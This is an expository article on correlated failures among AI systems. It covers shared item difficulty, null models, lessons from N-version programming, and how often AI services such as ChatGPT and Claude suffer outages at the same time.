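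Tieman and Markou borrowed the ecological idea of response diversity, the variety of ways species with a similar role respond to a disturbance. To estimate it for AI, they measured how much more a compression program could shorten two models' responses together than separately. This diversity estimate only weakly predicted shared failures on other tests, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

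### Errors in forecasts and estimates

When a task requires a numerical answer, researchers measure the size and direction of each error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked Claude Sonnet and two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, which the formula would convert to an effective number of 1.2 models out of three.

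That figure can't be compared with those from Kohli's panel, because every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose half the outcomes are yes, and two forecasters independently pick random numbers around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04. The two forecasters' errors then have a correlation of 0.25/0.29 = 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated.

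Spiro compares 0.77 with published values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures used the same definition of error and similar questions. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, reports an average correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models. Measures less sensitive to extreme values gave 0.64 to 0.67. Models may overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which would correlate their errors even if they shared no specific misconceptions. Removing a linear trend with the size of the true answer partly corrects for this, and the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69.

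When the researchers asked the same model a question repeatedly, the deviations from its average answer were almost uncorrelated. Asking repeatedly can therefore average out a model's random variation, but not the errors it shares with other models on particular items.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, along with older systems such as Command R and WizardLM-2 from 2024. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

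The majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. If models with the same accuracies had failed independently, their majority would have been right on about 98%. Shared failures account for the gap. Weak models don't explain it, because the 98% estimate already includes them, even the least accurate, which was right on only 57.7%.

Manrique and colleagues did not calculate VR, but it depends only on the error rates and the number of models failing on each question, so their counts set a lower limit on it. All 15 models succeeded on 95 questions, all failed on five, and between one and three succeeded on another 22. Even if the same number of models had failed on each of the remaining 183 questions, the variance of the number failing would be 11.7. Independent models would have a variance of 2.7. VR is therefore at least 4.3, and the 15 models are equivalent to at most 3.5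 independent ones.

Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It is unclear how far this exceeds chance. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is automatically 100% whenever only one model fails.

### When every system fails

VR, φ and the effective number depend only on how the systems fail in pairs, so they cannot determine how often all the systems fail at once. On the first four items in the invented table, each system fails half the time, every pairwise error correlation is 0, and VR is 1. Reversing every success and failure leaves all three figures unchanged but changes how often all the systems fail at once.

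| | Independent systems | Items 1 to 4 | Items 1 to 4 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective number | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Items where all three fail | 12.5% | 25% | 0% |
| Items where a majority fail | 50% | 25% | 75% |

The effective number therefore doesn't determine how well a vote will work either. A vote would succeed on 75% of the original four items but only 25% of the reversed ones.

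Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations among three or more systems cannot determine how often all of them fail on the same item. That rate limits any method that picks one of the systems' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable system. If all the systems fail on 5% of items, no such method can succeed on more than 95%.

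Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. They included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and many smaller systems available in mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the failures of every pair of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%. The 95% interval for the observed rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, so the size of the excess is uncertain. Shared failures also occurred in programming, where 18 models all failed on five of 63 problems.

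The shortfall grew with the number of systems. The pairwise prediction is exact for two systems by construction, but for 67 it was too low by a factor of about 2.5. Chen explains this with a mixture in which all systems fail on the same small share of items and fail independently on the rest. Adding systems soon eliminates most of the independent joint failures, but none of the shared ones. A pairwise model attributes the same correlation to many items that only some systems fail, so it underestimates how many items they all fail.

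The question format also affects how often models fail together. Chen's models answered the same 79 science questions with and without a list of options. They never all failed on the same question when given options, but they all failed on ten (12.7%) without them. When many models choose from a short list, lucky guesses can hide a shared gap in knowledge, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all systems would fail in ordinary use.

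Some of these total failures reflect the test more than the systems. Of the five questions that every model got wrong in the Colombian benchmark, one depended on a document the models were not given, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. Researchers can inspect such items individually, which is harder with the many partial failures that contribute to VR.

The number of questions that every model fails is usually small, so it needs a margin of error. On another set of 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models failed, but the true rate could still be nearly 3%.

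## Shared difficulty and the choice of baseline for AI failures

Two AI systems can fail on the same items even if their developers shared no data, code or staff, because some items are harder than others. Software engineers described this effect in the 1980s for programs that separate teams had written to do the same job. Shared difficulty accounts for some of the correlation between AI systems' failures, but researchers disagree about how much, largely because they measure difficulty in different ways.

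### Separate teams, shared failures

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. A computer runs every version and takes the majority answer, so a system with three versions still works if one of them fails. Cost mostly limited the method to safety-critical systems, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with it again.

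*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) formalized the method. In its model, each input has a difficulty d, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function* (Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen) later estimated d from real programs. Item difficulty for AI systems is the same quantity as d.

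Two teams that work separately fail independently on any single input, so both fail on it with probability d². Averaging over the inputs gives

**probability that both fail = mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d.**

If every input is equally difficult, the variance is zero and the programs fail together as often as independence predicts. Any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than that.

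Suppose a system fails with probability 0.4 on half the items and never fails on the rest.

| | Hard half | Easy half | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one system fails | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Chance that two systems both fail | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 |

Multiplying the overall failure rates would predict a joint failure rate of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The actual rate is 0.08, and the extra 0.04 is the variance of difficulty. Dividing this variance by p(1 − p) = 0.16 gives a pairwise error correlation of 0.25. A developer could combine any number of such systems and never get the equivalent of more than four independent ones, even though the systems share only the items.

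A majority vote among three of these systems fails on 17.6% of items, compared with 20% for one system and 10.4% for a vote among three systems that fail independently on 20% of items each. Voting can even increase the failure rate. If a quarter of the items had a difficulty of 0.8 and the rest had a difficulty of 0, each system would still fail on 20% of items, but a majority vote would fail on 22.4%. This is because most systems would usually be wrong on the hard items, and they would outvote any that were right. Eckhardt and Lee therefore worked out a condition under which several versions are better than one.

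In this model, the correlation cannot be negative because a variance cannot be negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to versions that teams develop by different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. The variance is then replaced by the covariance between the two difficulties, which can be negative. For example, if programs from one method fail with probability 0.4 on only half the inputs, and programs from another fail with probability 0.4 on only the other half, two programs from different methods never fail on the same input, and their error correlation is −0.25.

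### The test with 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Each version was very reliable on its own, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

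The effect of difficulty is more striking when programs are highly reliable. Suppose 0.1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.5 and the rest have none. Each program fails on one input in 2,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 4 million, but they actually fail together on one in 4,000.

In a questionnaire, the programmers named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. This fits the difficulty explanation, but it does not show where the difficulty came from. Those parts may be hard for anyone, or the programmers may have found them hard because they had learned programming in similar ways.

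Critics defended N-version programming against these results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had examined one hypothesis about the method, that versions fail independently. Extra versions can still be useful if that hypothesis is false, and later researchers still expected several versions to be considerably more reliable than one, though far less reliable than independence would imply.

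### Adding difficulty to the null model

Many studies of AI systems use the null model that Knight and Leveson rejected, in which each system has its own failure rate and all items are equally difficult. Kim's and Goel's teams both adjusted for accuracy this way. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested what happens when the null model also lets items differ in difficulty.

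They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. In its simplest form,

probability of a correct answer = Φ(a × ability + e),

where e measures how easy the item is and a measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns any number into a probability. It is 0.16 at −1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.84 at 1. A model with an ability of 0 therefore gets an item right 84% of the time if e is 1, and 16% of the time if e is −1. On a test with equal numbers of these two kinds of item, two unrelated models with an ability of 0 would have an error correlation of 0.47.

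Jo and colleagues estimated the models' abilities and the item values from the models' answers. They then subtracted the predicted probability of a correct answer from each result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and correlated these residuals between models. A positive correlation means that two models succeed and fail together more than their abilities and the items' difficulty would predict.

The data came from the two leaderboards Kim's team had used, with 72 AI models on Helm and 451 on Hugging Face. The AI models were clearly correlated under three null models without item difficulty, including versions of Kim's and Goel's. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations on both leaderboards, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

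Part of this result follows from the method. Choosing a separate difficulty for each item makes the predicted number of failures on it nearly equal to the observed number, so the models' residuals on each item sum to nearly zero. Similarly, if the total across species is fixed, their covariances must be negative on balance. For 72 models with equally variable residuals that sum to exactly zero on each item, the average correlation between models is −1/71, or about −0.014, however strongly the models share failures. The method can still show that some pairs are more alike than others, but it cannot detect a failure that all the models share.

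### The set of models matters

This is why the answer also depends on which models a researcher includes. If a researcher tests only five systems that are copies of one another and fail on the same 20% of items, every item looks either impossible or trivial, and difficulty explains every result. If the researcher adds five unrelated systems that each fail on a random 20% of items, about 60% of the ten systems fail on the items that defeat the copies, and about 10% fail on the others. The copies fail more often than these rates predict on the first group of items and less often on the second, so their residuals are perfectly correlated.

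Jo and colleagues found this pattern in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the excess correlation among these models almost disappeared, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies.

They also trained 57 simpler systems to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were neural networks and logistic regressions. The forests seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone, but their measured correlation rose as the researchers added the other systems and then 25 artificial ones whose successes were random. Excess correlation is therefore hardest to detect when all the systems are alike.

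### A null model can explain anything

Jo and colleagues also proved that, for any pattern of joint successes and failures, some null model makes the systems independent. The invented systems X, Y and Z from the previous section illustrate the proof. They fail together on one item, fail alone on one item each and all succeed on the other four. A null model can treat each of these five patterns as a separate type of item. Within a type, each system's chance of failure is either 0 or 1, so its results don't vary and can't be correlated with another system's.

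Such a null model only relabels the results. It cannot predict which type a new item will belong to, and for 20 systems it may need more than a million types. The theorem therefore shows that researchers cannot choose a null model by how well it fits, but it does not show that correlations between AI systems are unreal. On both leaderboards, residual correlations moved towards zero as Jo and colleagues allowed for more kinds of ability in each model, up to 64.

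Jo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance, from theory, which kinds of variation the null model may explain, and then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. On Hugging Face, allowing the null model two kinds of ability split the AI models into two clusters, which matched the models' developers and families better than the subjects in which the models did well. Jo and colleagues did not think a null model should account for shared origins, so they concluded that some of the excess correlation on that leaderboard is real. On Helm, one kind of ability described the models well, which could mean either that the models are independent or that they are too alike for the data to show what they share.

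### Difficulty according to people

Kohli found that nine language-model judges were worth about two independent ones. To measure difficulty without using the models, Kohli rated an item as harder the more its 100 human annotators disagreed, then divided the 1,000 items into three equal groups by difficulty.

For each judge and group, Kohli recorded how often the judge gave each answer when a particular answer was correct. Kohli then simulated the nine judges' votes 10,000 times for each item, drawing each vote independently from these frequencies. The simulated majority vote was right on about 94% of items, but the real one was right on 72%. Kohli attributed only 6.8% of this shortfall to shared difficulty, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three. Across three datasets, 66% to 87% of the shortfall remained unexplained.

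Kohli also measured how much difficulty contributes to the correlation by shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. This kept the effect of difficulty but broke any other link between judges. The average pairwise error correlation fell from 0.39 in the real data to 0.06 after shuffling, so by this measure difficulty accounts for about 15% of the correlation.

The judges failed on 32% of items on average. Under Eckhardt and Lee's formula, a correlation of 0.06 would arise if they failed on about 18%, 32% and 47% of items in the three groups. For difficulty to produce the full 0.39, the standard deviation of the chance of failure across items would have to be about 0.29, two and a half times that between the groups. Items with equal human disagreement may well differ that much in difficulty for language models, but we cannot tell from the human labels whether they do.

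Ambiguous wording does not fully explain the correlation between judges either. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones, implying an average correlation of about 0.30.

### Why the two measures disagree

Jo's method counts an item as difficult if many models fail on it, while Kohli's counts it as difficult if people disagree about it. The methods differ on the items that matter most here, those that people find easy and models get wrong.

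| Reason for the models' results | Difficulty estimated from models | Difficulty estimated from people |
|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | High | High |
| The models learned the same false claim | High | Low |
| The task suits people but not language models | High | Low |
| The task suits language models but not people | Low | High |

Counting the letters in a word is an example of the third row. Language models process text in chunks that are often several letters long, and many early models miscounted letters that a child could count. A null model based on the language models' own results would classify these items as hard and show little excess correlation in the shared failures, while one based on human results would classify them as easy and show strong excess correlation.

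Both descriptions are accurate. The first kind of null model removes everything the language models share, including flaws from similar training, so it tends to overstate how much of the correlation comes from the items. The second tends to understate it, because human disagreement is only a rough guide to which items are hard for a language model. The true share is probably between Jo's result, in which difficulty could explain most of the correlation, and Kohli's, in which it explained little. The studies also used different models and questions, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

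### Leaving out the pair being tested

A compromise is to estimate difficulty from AI systems other than the two being compared. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, did this for 18 models from six families on 1,000 biology and psychology questions. For each pair, the difficulty of a question was the share of the other 16 models that failed on it. They fitted a curve for each model showing how its chance of failure rose with difficulty, and then calculated

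**co-failure residual = average, over all items, of (1 if both fail, otherwise 0) − p × q,**

where p and q are the two models' predicted chances of failing on the item. If difficulty explains all the shared failures, the residual should be close to zero.

The main index gives easy items more weight: it multiplies each item's term by the share of the other models that got the item right. If two models each have a 90% chance of failing on a hard item and fail independently, both will fail 81% of the time. A joint failure therefore adds only 0.19 to the sum, while a success by either model subtracts 0.81. That success may show only that the model is capable, not that the two fail for different reasons. On an easy item where each has a 10% chance of failing, a joint failure is much more surprising and adds 0.99.

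Kuai and colleagues simulated independent failures to see how large the index could become by chance. Many pairs of models exceeded that level, both within families such as Llama and between companies. GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models with significant links.

The index also helped predict which models an AI judge would be too generous to. Its rank correlation with this bias was 0.51 on a separate set of questions, compared with 0.06 for an ordinary correlation between the models. Removing the extra weight on easy items lowered the figure to 0.29, and on mathematics problems from 0.44 to 0.03. Giving easy items even more weight also weakened the relationship. The prediction therefore depends heavily on a weighting that Kuai and colleagues chose partly because it worked.

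Leaving out the tested pair stops the two models from influencing their own baseline. It does not help if the other 16 models have the same flaw, because the item will still look difficult. The residual can show that two models share more failures with each other than with the rest, but not how much all 18 share. Errors in the difficulty estimate instead make the residual too high, because they leave some real variation in difficulty uncorrected. If an item has a true difficulty of 0.5, the share of 16 independent models that fail on it can easily be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

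The same problem affects comparisons of wrong answers. If one of three wrong options attracts 75% of the models that fail and the other two attract 12.5% each, two of these models choosing independently will match 59% of the time, close to the 60% that Kim's team observed. Like Tieman and Markou, Kuai and colleagues therefore used the other models' answers to estimate how attractive each wrong option was, and they still found significant agreement for some pairs of models. But an option may be attractive because it is plausible to anyone, or because the models learned the same mistake.

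### Asking the same question many times

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. This allows a test that ecologists can't run, because they can't repeat the same drought year.

Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, asked eight language-model classifiers to judge whether a response to a user was unsafe. They ran each classifier 100 times on each of 20 prompts. Across runs of the same prompt, the average correlations between pairs of classifiers' answers were between −0.10 and 0.15. With all prompts pooled, the correlations reached 0.69. A test of whether all eight classifiers answered independently was significant for one of the 20 prompts, as expected by chance.

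The independence within a prompt is unsurprising, because the classifiers have no access to one another's answers and there is no reason for run 37 of one to be related to run 37 of another. The result confirms that they do not share random variation, but it cannot explain why the same prompts tend to be hard for several of them. The 0.69 figure is also not an error correlation, because it includes agreement on correct answers.

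*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found the same pattern in the errors of 2.5 million numerical estimates. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its errors were almost uncorrelated. Across questions, the error correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the error by a median of 1.7%.

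The choice of baseline also mattered here. Some runs of the experiment used a different version of the instructions, which shifted all the answers in those runs. When the researchers compared answers with the average for each question, without accounting for the run, the correlation for one model rose to 0.65. The shared instructions caused this rise, which could have been mistaken for a link between the answers themselves.

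The study does not identify why different models err on the same questions. Similar training text, features of the questions and errors in the answer key could all contribute. A check of the key flagged the answers to 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so errors in the key are unlikely to be the main cause.

### Difficulty compared with weather

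Item difficulty acts much like environmental forcing. A hard item makes many systems more likely to fail, just as a drought sets back many plants. Systems can also respond differently, as species do. Littlewood and Miller's two development methods resemble the ducks and wading birds that prefer different water levels. Independence is unrealistic for AI systems, as it is for species, but it is still a useful baseline.

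The comparison with ecology is limited because researchers can measure an item's difficulty only by seeing how people or systems perform on it, whereas ecologists can measure rainfall without counting any plants. An estimate of difficulty can therefore more easily absorb the dependence that researchers want to explain.

Species also affect one another, so the covariances that remain after accounting for the weather may show evidence of competition. AI systems that answer separately do not compete, so a negative residual correlation means only that different items are hard for them. A positive one may come from common training data, copying between systems, or difficulty that the null model did not account for.

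Finally, researchers choose which items go into a test, but they can't choose the mix of years that nature produces. In the example with a hard half and an easy half, the error correlation is 0.25. With the same systems, it would be 0 on a test that contained only the hard half, and 0.38 on one where only a tenth of the items were hard.

### How often, and why

Whether to remove difficulty depends on the question. A hospital that uses two AI systems to check each other needs to know how often both will miss the same problem. In the example with two halves, both fail on 8% of cases, twice the rate given by multiplying their separate failure rates. The systems would show no excess correlation against a null model with the right difficulties, but the hospital would still face those joint failures. For this purpose, difficulty should stay in the measurement, and the test items should resemble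 the cases the systems will handle in use.

Removing difficulty makes sense when we want to know why the systems fail together, because the remedy depends on the cause. If some cases are hard for any system, replacing one system with another of similar ability will not help much, and the hospital might do better to send those cases to a specialist. If both systems learned the same mistake from similar data, a system with different training could catch it.

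Answers to test items alone cannot fully separate these causes, since an item that every available system fails looks the same in both cases. Controlled training could provide better evidence. A developer could train some pairs of systems on the same data and other pairs on different data, keep everything else alike, and compare how often both systems in a pair fail the same items. Difficulty would affect both kinds of pair, so a difference in their rates of shared failure would point to the data. Gross and colleagues used a similar comparison when they measured the synchrony of plants grown together and in separate plots.

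## Measuring whether AI services fail at the same time

Tests on fixed items show which questions AI systems get wrong, but a system can also fail by being unavailable. A company that keeps Claude as a backup for ChatGPT needs to know how often both are down at once. The natural way to record this is a table with one row per hour and one column per service, which resembles an ecological survey more closely than a table of test items does. It also has the same problems ecologists face with autocorrelation, shared cycles and short records.

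### Building an hourly record

VR can be calculated from either outage records or error rates. An outage record is the simplest option, with a 1 for each hour a service was down and a 0 for every other hour. Error rates, the share of requests that fail, give more information because they distinguish a total outage from an hour in which 3% of requests failed.

A 0-or-1 record needs a rule for what counts as down. If any failure within an hour counts, a five-minute outage marks the whole hour as down, and outages at 9:05 and 9:50 look simultaneous. Shorter intervals reduce this problem.

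Most published figures come from status pages, where companies decide which of their own incidents to report and when each one began. OpenAI warns that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and error types, so a particular customer's experience may differ. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI also counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes of downtime.

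Companies sometimes report the same outage many times. Wu (2026) merged 8,189 reports into 5,868 incidents in *AIDA*, a registry of AI outages. One outage of Kimi, a Chinese model, had produced 35 consecutive hourly reports.

Researchers could instead run probes, programs that send each service a short request every few minutes and record whether a usable answer comes back. If the probe's own connection fails, every service seems to go down at once, much as a poor observer can miscount every species. Running probes on several networks would expose this error. Outside monitoring services can also depend on the supplier that has failed. Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of problems, briefly went down during an outage at the internet company Cloudflare, according to w.media's *Cloudflare outage affects global internet services* (2025). Researchers should therefore leave missing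 readings blank.

Simple probes also miss some failures. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes faults in the software that passes requests from applications to several model providers and finds that standard monitoring of delays, error rates and uptime cannot detect them.

### Four services with a shared supplier

Suppose four services are each down for 1% of hours. Half of that downtime comes from a supplier whose failures take down all four, and the rest comes from separate, independent faults. Any two services are then down together for about 0.5% of hours, compared with 0.01% if all their outages were independent. Their covariance is about 0.005 − 0.0001 = 0.0049, and each has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so

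**pairwise correlation ≈ 0.0049 ÷ 0.0099 ≈ 0.5.**

VR is about 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the effective number of services is 4/2.5 = 1.6. All four are down together for about 44 hours a year, compared with about a third of a second if their outages were independent.

The 1% downtime is somewhat high for the largest services. Notebookcheck gives company-reported 90-day uptimes of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. The correlation roughly equals the shared fraction of the downtime, so if only a quarter of the downtime came from the supplier, the correlation would be about 0.25 and the effective number would be 2.3.

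A year has 8,760 hours, but if each outage lasts four hours, the 44 hours of shared downtime come from only 11 outages. A three-month record would contain two or three of them. The table shows how much the results for a three-month record depend on the number of shared outages, assuming each service also has 11 hours of separate downtime.

| Shared outages in three months | Correlation | VR | Effective number |
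|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

If shared outages occur at random, about a quarter of three-month records would contain at most one, and one in seven would contain five or more.

A full year of data would estimate the correlation to within about 0.17 either way, with 95% confidence. Treating every hour as a separate observation would make that margin look half as wide. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 would take about three years, or roughly twice as long if outages vary widely in length. Real outage lengths do vary widely. Chu's team found that services resolved most failures within three hours, but 6% to 8% lasted over a day. Outages also come in clusters. OpenAI had four incidents in four days in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together*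 (2026).

A record long enough for a precise estimate may no longer describe the current services, because they change over several years. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) summarises an analysis of Downdetector reports on four AI apps. The analysis counted days on which an app had more than ten times its usual number of reports, and found six in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them at Claude.

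### What published outage counts show

Chu and colleagues collected outage reports from the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI up to August 2024. For each pair of services, they counted the days when both had an outage. The expected numbers below are calculated as if each service's outage rate was constant throughout its record.

| Pair | Days with outages at both | Expected if independent |
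|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | 7 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT and Character.AI | 1 | 3.2 |
| Claude and Character.AI | 0 | 2.0 |
| Claude and Anthropic's API | 24 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT had outages on 63 of 565 days, and Claude had outages on 29. If the outages were independent, the expected number of days on which both services failed would be 29 × 63/565 = 3.2.

Chu's team reported no correlation between services from different companies and suggested using one as a backup for another. However, ChatGPT and Claude shared seven outage days, more than expected, with a correlation of about 0.11. Independent services would share seven or more about 4% of the time, but the study covered 19 pairs from different companies, so one such result is unsurprising. Both companies also had more failures on weekdays, which raises the number of shared outage days expected by chance. If every outage had fallen on a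 weekday, that number would be 4.5. Outages on the same day also may not have overlapped.

Claude and Character.AI both used Google's cloud but never had outages on the same day, so sharing a supplier does not guarantee frequent joint failures. Services from the same company are much poorer backups for each other. The correlation between Claude and Anthropic's API was about 0.88, and 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services. But only 8% of OpenAI's incidents affected all four of its services.

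Wu's registry is more recent and covers 17 model developers. It lists 709 disruptions that affected software developers and lasted 1 to 24 hours. At least one company had such a disruption in 2,215 of 15,600 hours, or 14%. That total does not show how often disruptions at different companies overlapped, but the registry is public, so researchers could use it to build the hourly table and calculate VR.

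### Outages at shared suppliers

On 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses made a widely used database unreliable in one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), as Sayer (2025) reported. Perplexity, an AI search service, attributed its outage to AWS. Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) adds that ChatGPT's operator reported disruptions. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, among the affected services. The link to AWS is clearest for Perplexity, which named it as the cause.

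The Cloudflare outage came four weeks later, on 18 November. Cloudflare carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors. The file then exceeded a limit, which crashed the software that routes traffic. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT and OpenAI's video tool Sora among the affected services, says Claude was reportedly affected too, and gives the downtime as about five and a half hours. In the four-service example, one outage of that length would account for an eighth of a year's shared downtime.

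A supplier's fault produces synchrony only if several AI services depend on the part that failed. Among the disruptions in Wu's registry with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud supplier. The share that affected several services at once could be smaller, because AI companies use different clouds. Better records would help, since 95% of status reports give no cause. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into four types of failure, and people who classified them independently agreed closely.

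The most striking recent case, whose cause is unclear, was on 3 September 2026. ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok were down together for 93 minutes, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026). That figure counts ChatGPT's outage from 14:43 UTC, but Notebookcheck counts it from 14:58, which would shorten the overlap to 78 minutes. Some users also reported problems with Gemini, but Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

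SpaceXAI blamed Grok's outage on a failure at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "compute partners". ITPro reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, so the same failure might also explain Claude's outage. But Anthropic mentioned only infrastructure problems, OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Ticong found that no company had linked the incidents.

Without a suitable baseline, it is hard to tell whether services fail together more often than they would by chance. Suppose three services each have random three-hour outages that take up 1% of hours. If outages are equally likely at any time, all three services will be down at once about once in 110 years. If every outage falls within the same 40-hour working week, this will happen about once in six or seven years. The second case is extreme, but Chu's team found that incidents peaked between 8:00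 and 16:00 Pacific time.

One possible null model shifts each service's record cyclically by a random number of whole weeks, which would also preserve its weekly pattern. With two services and one year of data, there are only 52 possible alignments, so the p-value could not be below about 2%. The test would also need to account for the rise in outages over time.

### When users switch services

Services can also fail together without a common supplier. If one goes down, its users may move to another and overload it. Traffic would then show compensation even though the failures were synchronous.

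Suppose four services each receive 100 requests a second and can handle up to 125. If one fails and 60% of its traffic moves in equal shares to the other three, each receives 120 and stays within capacity. If two fail, the remaining two each receive 160 and are overloaded.

On 3 September, ChatGPT went down more than an hour after Claude and Grok. ITPro reported that some people suspected users of those two services had overwhelmed it. The order of events fits this explanation, but Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, found no verified evidence that traffic from Claude caused ChatGPT's outage.

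Some evidence supports separate parts of the process. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reports that searches for alternatives rose during a ChatGPT outage of more than ten hours. This shows that users were interested in switching, but not that they overloaded other services. OpenAI found that a surge of new accounts and logins had overloaded one of its databases, so demand can cause an outage.

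None of these sources shows an outage at one AI service causing an outage at another. The closest case is in Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*, which suggests that new users may have contributed to Claude becoming overloaded while a boycott was encouraging people to leave ChatGPT. But these users were leaving because of OpenAI's agreement with the US military, and ChatGPT had not failed.

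Many users may wait out an outage instead of switching to another AI service. Wu studied people who write automated trading programs for the Ethereum blockchain. During OpenAI outages, they released new programs at 68% of the usual rate (95% interval 48% to 94%), which suggests that many did not switch successfully. However, blockchain records do not show which AI services they used.

To test whether displaced demand causes outages, researchers would need hourly traffic figures from several companies. If users leaving a failed service overload a second one, traffic at the second should rise after the first fails and before the second's errors increase. This rise in traffic followed by errors should recur across many outages, and should be more common than at the same hour in ordinary weeks.

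### Brief outages and slow changes

Calculating VR separately for each timescale could show whether services share brief outages, slow changes in reliability or both. Chu's team measured weekly cycles within each company's incidents but did not do this calculation.

Supplier failures that last a few hours would mainly affect short timescales. For random four-hour outages, only about 5% of the variance is at timescales longer than a week. Shared working hours would produce synchrony at timescales of one day and one week. Model updates could change error rates for weeks or months. If companies update at different times, those slow changes might be unrelated even though the services share brief outages.

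The method needs readings at regular intervals, even when nothing seems wrong. It also needs error rates to detect slow changes, because a status page would probably never report a rise from 0.2% to 0.6% after an update as an outage. Hourly readings would still miss the fastest changes. During part of the Cloudflare outage, the system produced either a good or a bad file every five minutes, so websites repeatedly recovered and failed again. An hourly record of whether each service had failed would show this as one continuous outage.
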